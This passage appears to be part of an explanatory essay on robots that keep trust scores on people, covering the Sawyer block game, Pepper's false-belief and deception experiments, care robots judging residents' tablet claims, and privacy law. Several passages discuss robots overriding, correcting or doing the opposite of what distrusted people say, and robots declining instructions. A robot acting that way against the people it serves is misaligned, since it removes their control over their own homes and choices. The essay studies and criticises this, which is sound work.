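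The comparison also changes two things, because the earlier robot could not correct anyone, while the new one can correct people and uses trust to decide whom to correct. A fairer baseline would be a robot that corrects every broken line, whoever built it. According to the published description, the new robot can tell when a line breaks the rule but leaves the mistake uncorrected if it trusts the person. This is why it did so badly with the partner who succeeded 50 times and then failed 50 times. It ended with 54 good memories of this partner and 50 bad ones, so it had never corrected the partner's mistakes. A robot that corrected everybody would probably have scored higher with this partner and no lower with the others.

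Distrusting a partner does almost no harm in the simulation, because the robot's own corrections seem to succeed every time. In the earlier experiment with the physical robot, the robot succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. If its corrections were no better than that, it would gain nothing by taking over from someone who succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and would do harm by taking over from anyone more skilled. The robot should therefore compare the person's success rate with its own. Under the published rule, it compares the person's rate with 50 per cent, so a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would not take over from a partner who succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

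The robot counts deliberate rule-breaking and honest mistakes the same way. The difference hardly affects whether it should fix the line, but it does affect what it should do afterwards, because an explanation can help someone who misunderstood the rule but won't stop someone trying to spoil the game.

A later version of Pepper responds differently to a person who has a false belief. In the experiment by Hellou and colleagues, one person puts a red ball in a box and leaves the room, and a second person moves it to another box. When the first person comes back and stands beside the empty box, Pepper infers that she still believes the ball is there and points to the box that holds it. If she stays and watches the second person move the ball but still goes to the empty box, Pepper infers that she doesn't want the ball and says so.

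This robot can represent an honest mistake, which the 2019 network would record as deception. The researchers suggest that the same ability could help stop a patient from taking the wrong medicine. So far, they have shown this ability only with two actors following a script. Pepper had learned in advance which face belonged to the searcher and which to the tricker, so it did not have to work out who was deceiving whom.

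Few robots outside simulation act on distrust of what people tell them. In the 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues, 55 of the 101 studies tested their models only in simulation. The review includes a simulated robot by Dorbala and others that accepts or rejects a person's guidance as it navigates.

### How people react

A robot that takes over and explains itself may still annoy its partner. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it, but that the robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. This suggests that Sawyer should offer a correction and let the person accept or refuse it, at least when a mistake would do no harm.

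Pretending to trust everyone can backfire. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* describes an experiment in which people and an iCub made perceptual judgments together and showed how far they trusted each other. The iCub was extremely accurate, but people did not learn from it when it showed high trust in them, because they took its trust as a sign of incompetence.

Asking for help may cause less trouble. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) studied a robot that collected objects and could either try by itself or ask its human supervisor for help. The researchers estimated that asking could increase the supervisor's trust when the task was hard. When the stakes are high, a robot could also check what everybody tells it, as pharmacists check every customer's name and date of birth, so that nobody has reason to take a check as an accusation.

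### Believing a statement and carrying out a request

People also make requests, which are neither true nor false. A resident with a poor memory is still entitled to decide who comes into her bedroom and whether a robot may wash her. If the robot gave less weight to her requests because her statements were unreliable, she would lose control of her own home.

This distinction matters for two uses that Patacchiola and Cangelosi proposed for their network in 2016. A robot given several commands at once could weigh them by each person's past reliability, and a care robot could adjust its help to elderly people whose reliability fluctuates.

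Weighing commands by reliability makes sense when people want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. If two people are guiding a robot to the same injured climber and one shouts "left" while the other shouts "right", it should follow the one who is usually correct. But if a resident asks for more heating and her visiting son asks for less, the robot needs to know whose home it is, not which of them has been right more often about stickers or tablets. Deciding on that basis is closer to the ranking by role that developers use for their assistants.

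Many requests also contain a claim. If the son says, "Give Mum her tablet, she hasn't had it yet", the robot has to consider whether he may ask for this and whether she has really missed the tablet. His record helps the robot judge only whether she missed it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline instructions, includes instructions with a false premise, one that the scene contradicts. It presents each instruction without history, so the speaker's past accuracy plays no part. That is reasonable if the robot can see that the premise is false, but the speaker's record becomes useful when the robot can't see the facts, as with a tablet that someone may already have swallowed.

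The proposal for elderly people works well if it changes how often the robot checks. Suppose a resident is right about her tablets 95 per cent of the time in the morning and 45 per cent in the evening, and a mistake is ten times as bad as a check. The robot should then check whenever she is more than 10 per cent likely to be wrong. Her average is 70 per cent, so a robot with a single score would check every time. With separate scores for morning and evening, it would check only in the evening.

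The same scores should not decide whether the robot accepts a refusal. If she says in the evening that she has taken her tablet, the robot can check the box, but it has nothing to check if she says she doesn't want it. It can then remind her what the tablet is for, or tell a nurse if she has agreed to that. People who can assess her should judge whether she is able to make the decision, and a count of misremembered tablets is weak evidence about it. Her right to decide also has limits unrelated to her memory. For example, a robot should refuse to give her ten tablets at once even if she has never been wrong.

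### Objections to keeping scores on people

Because Pepper forms its first impression of a stranger from how other people have treated it, it can distrust an honest newcomer for what somebody else did. Any robot has to assume something about strangers, and the effect of that assumption can wear off. In the block game, the robot ended up with a similar opinion of the 80 per cent partner whether it began by trusting or distrusting him, but this took many rounds, and a doctor on a home visit may speak to the robot only once. It would be fairer if other people's conduct affected how readily the robot checks a stranger's word, but never led it to do the opposite of what she says. The robot could also give her the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is even, as the 2021 version does, instead of acting at random like the 2019 version.

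A robot may also mistake one person for another. Vinanzi and colleagues reported no error rate for Pepper's face recognition. If Pepper mistook a nurse for a known tricker, it would do the opposite of what she said and then enter her answer in his record.

Robots can reduce this problem by allowing for uncertainty about who is speaking. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the speaker is the nurse, who is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent sure that she is a visitor who is right 10 per cent of the time. Her statement then has a 78 per cent chance of being true. A check with a penalty of 0.1 is now worthwhile, though it would not be if the robot were certain she was the nurse. The robot should also leave both records unchanged until it knows who spoke.

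A more serious objection is that the robot may distrust someone who is right. An iCub whose caregiver mixed up two words gives a lower reputation to people who use them correctly. In the block game, when the robot has four good memories of a partner and 50 recorded failures, she needs 46 successes in a row before it trusts her again, even if those failures were the robot's own misjudgments. The published designs of Pepper and Sawyer include no way for people to see or dispute their scores.

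If people could raise their scores by arguing, liars would benefit most. A complaint should therefore lead the robot to recheck the evidence before changing the score. Suppose the robot has recorded that a daughter was wrong when she said a medicine box was full, and she explains that the pharmacy delivered it after the robot last looked. The robot could leave that episode out of her score until somebody has checked the delivery time.

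To allow this, the robot has to keep a record of the episodes that produced each score, which conflicts with storing as little as possible about people. The sticker game needs only a few counts per person, but a person can't challenge a count without the details. One compromise is to keep the details for a few weeks, long enough for someone to object, and then delete everything except the totals.

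People judge one another on less evidence, and nobody can inspect those judgements either. But an unfair neighbour usually affects only a few people, whereas the same fault in a robot's software could affect every home that uses it. Trust scores could also be used in places where people have not agreed to be scored. In their 2026 review, Vinanzi and colleagues mention shop-security robots that could use trust estimates to pick out suspicious behaviour. If such a robot misjudged a customer, she might never learn why staff were watching her.

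In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers some of these concerns. It exempts people who handle data purely for their own household, but not a care home or a company that stores the robot's records. It gives special protection to facial data used to identify someone, and it lets people see their data and have errors corrected. People can also generally contest a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, and ask for a human to review it. A robot's decision to withhold medicine might qualify, though its choice of which box to open hardly would.

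The EU's AI Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, where scoring people's behaviour or character leads to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. A robot that checks a forgetful resident's tablet box because it scores her as unreliable is probably well outside the ban. It is much less certain that a care home could legally use the same score to decide whether to believe her complaints about staff.
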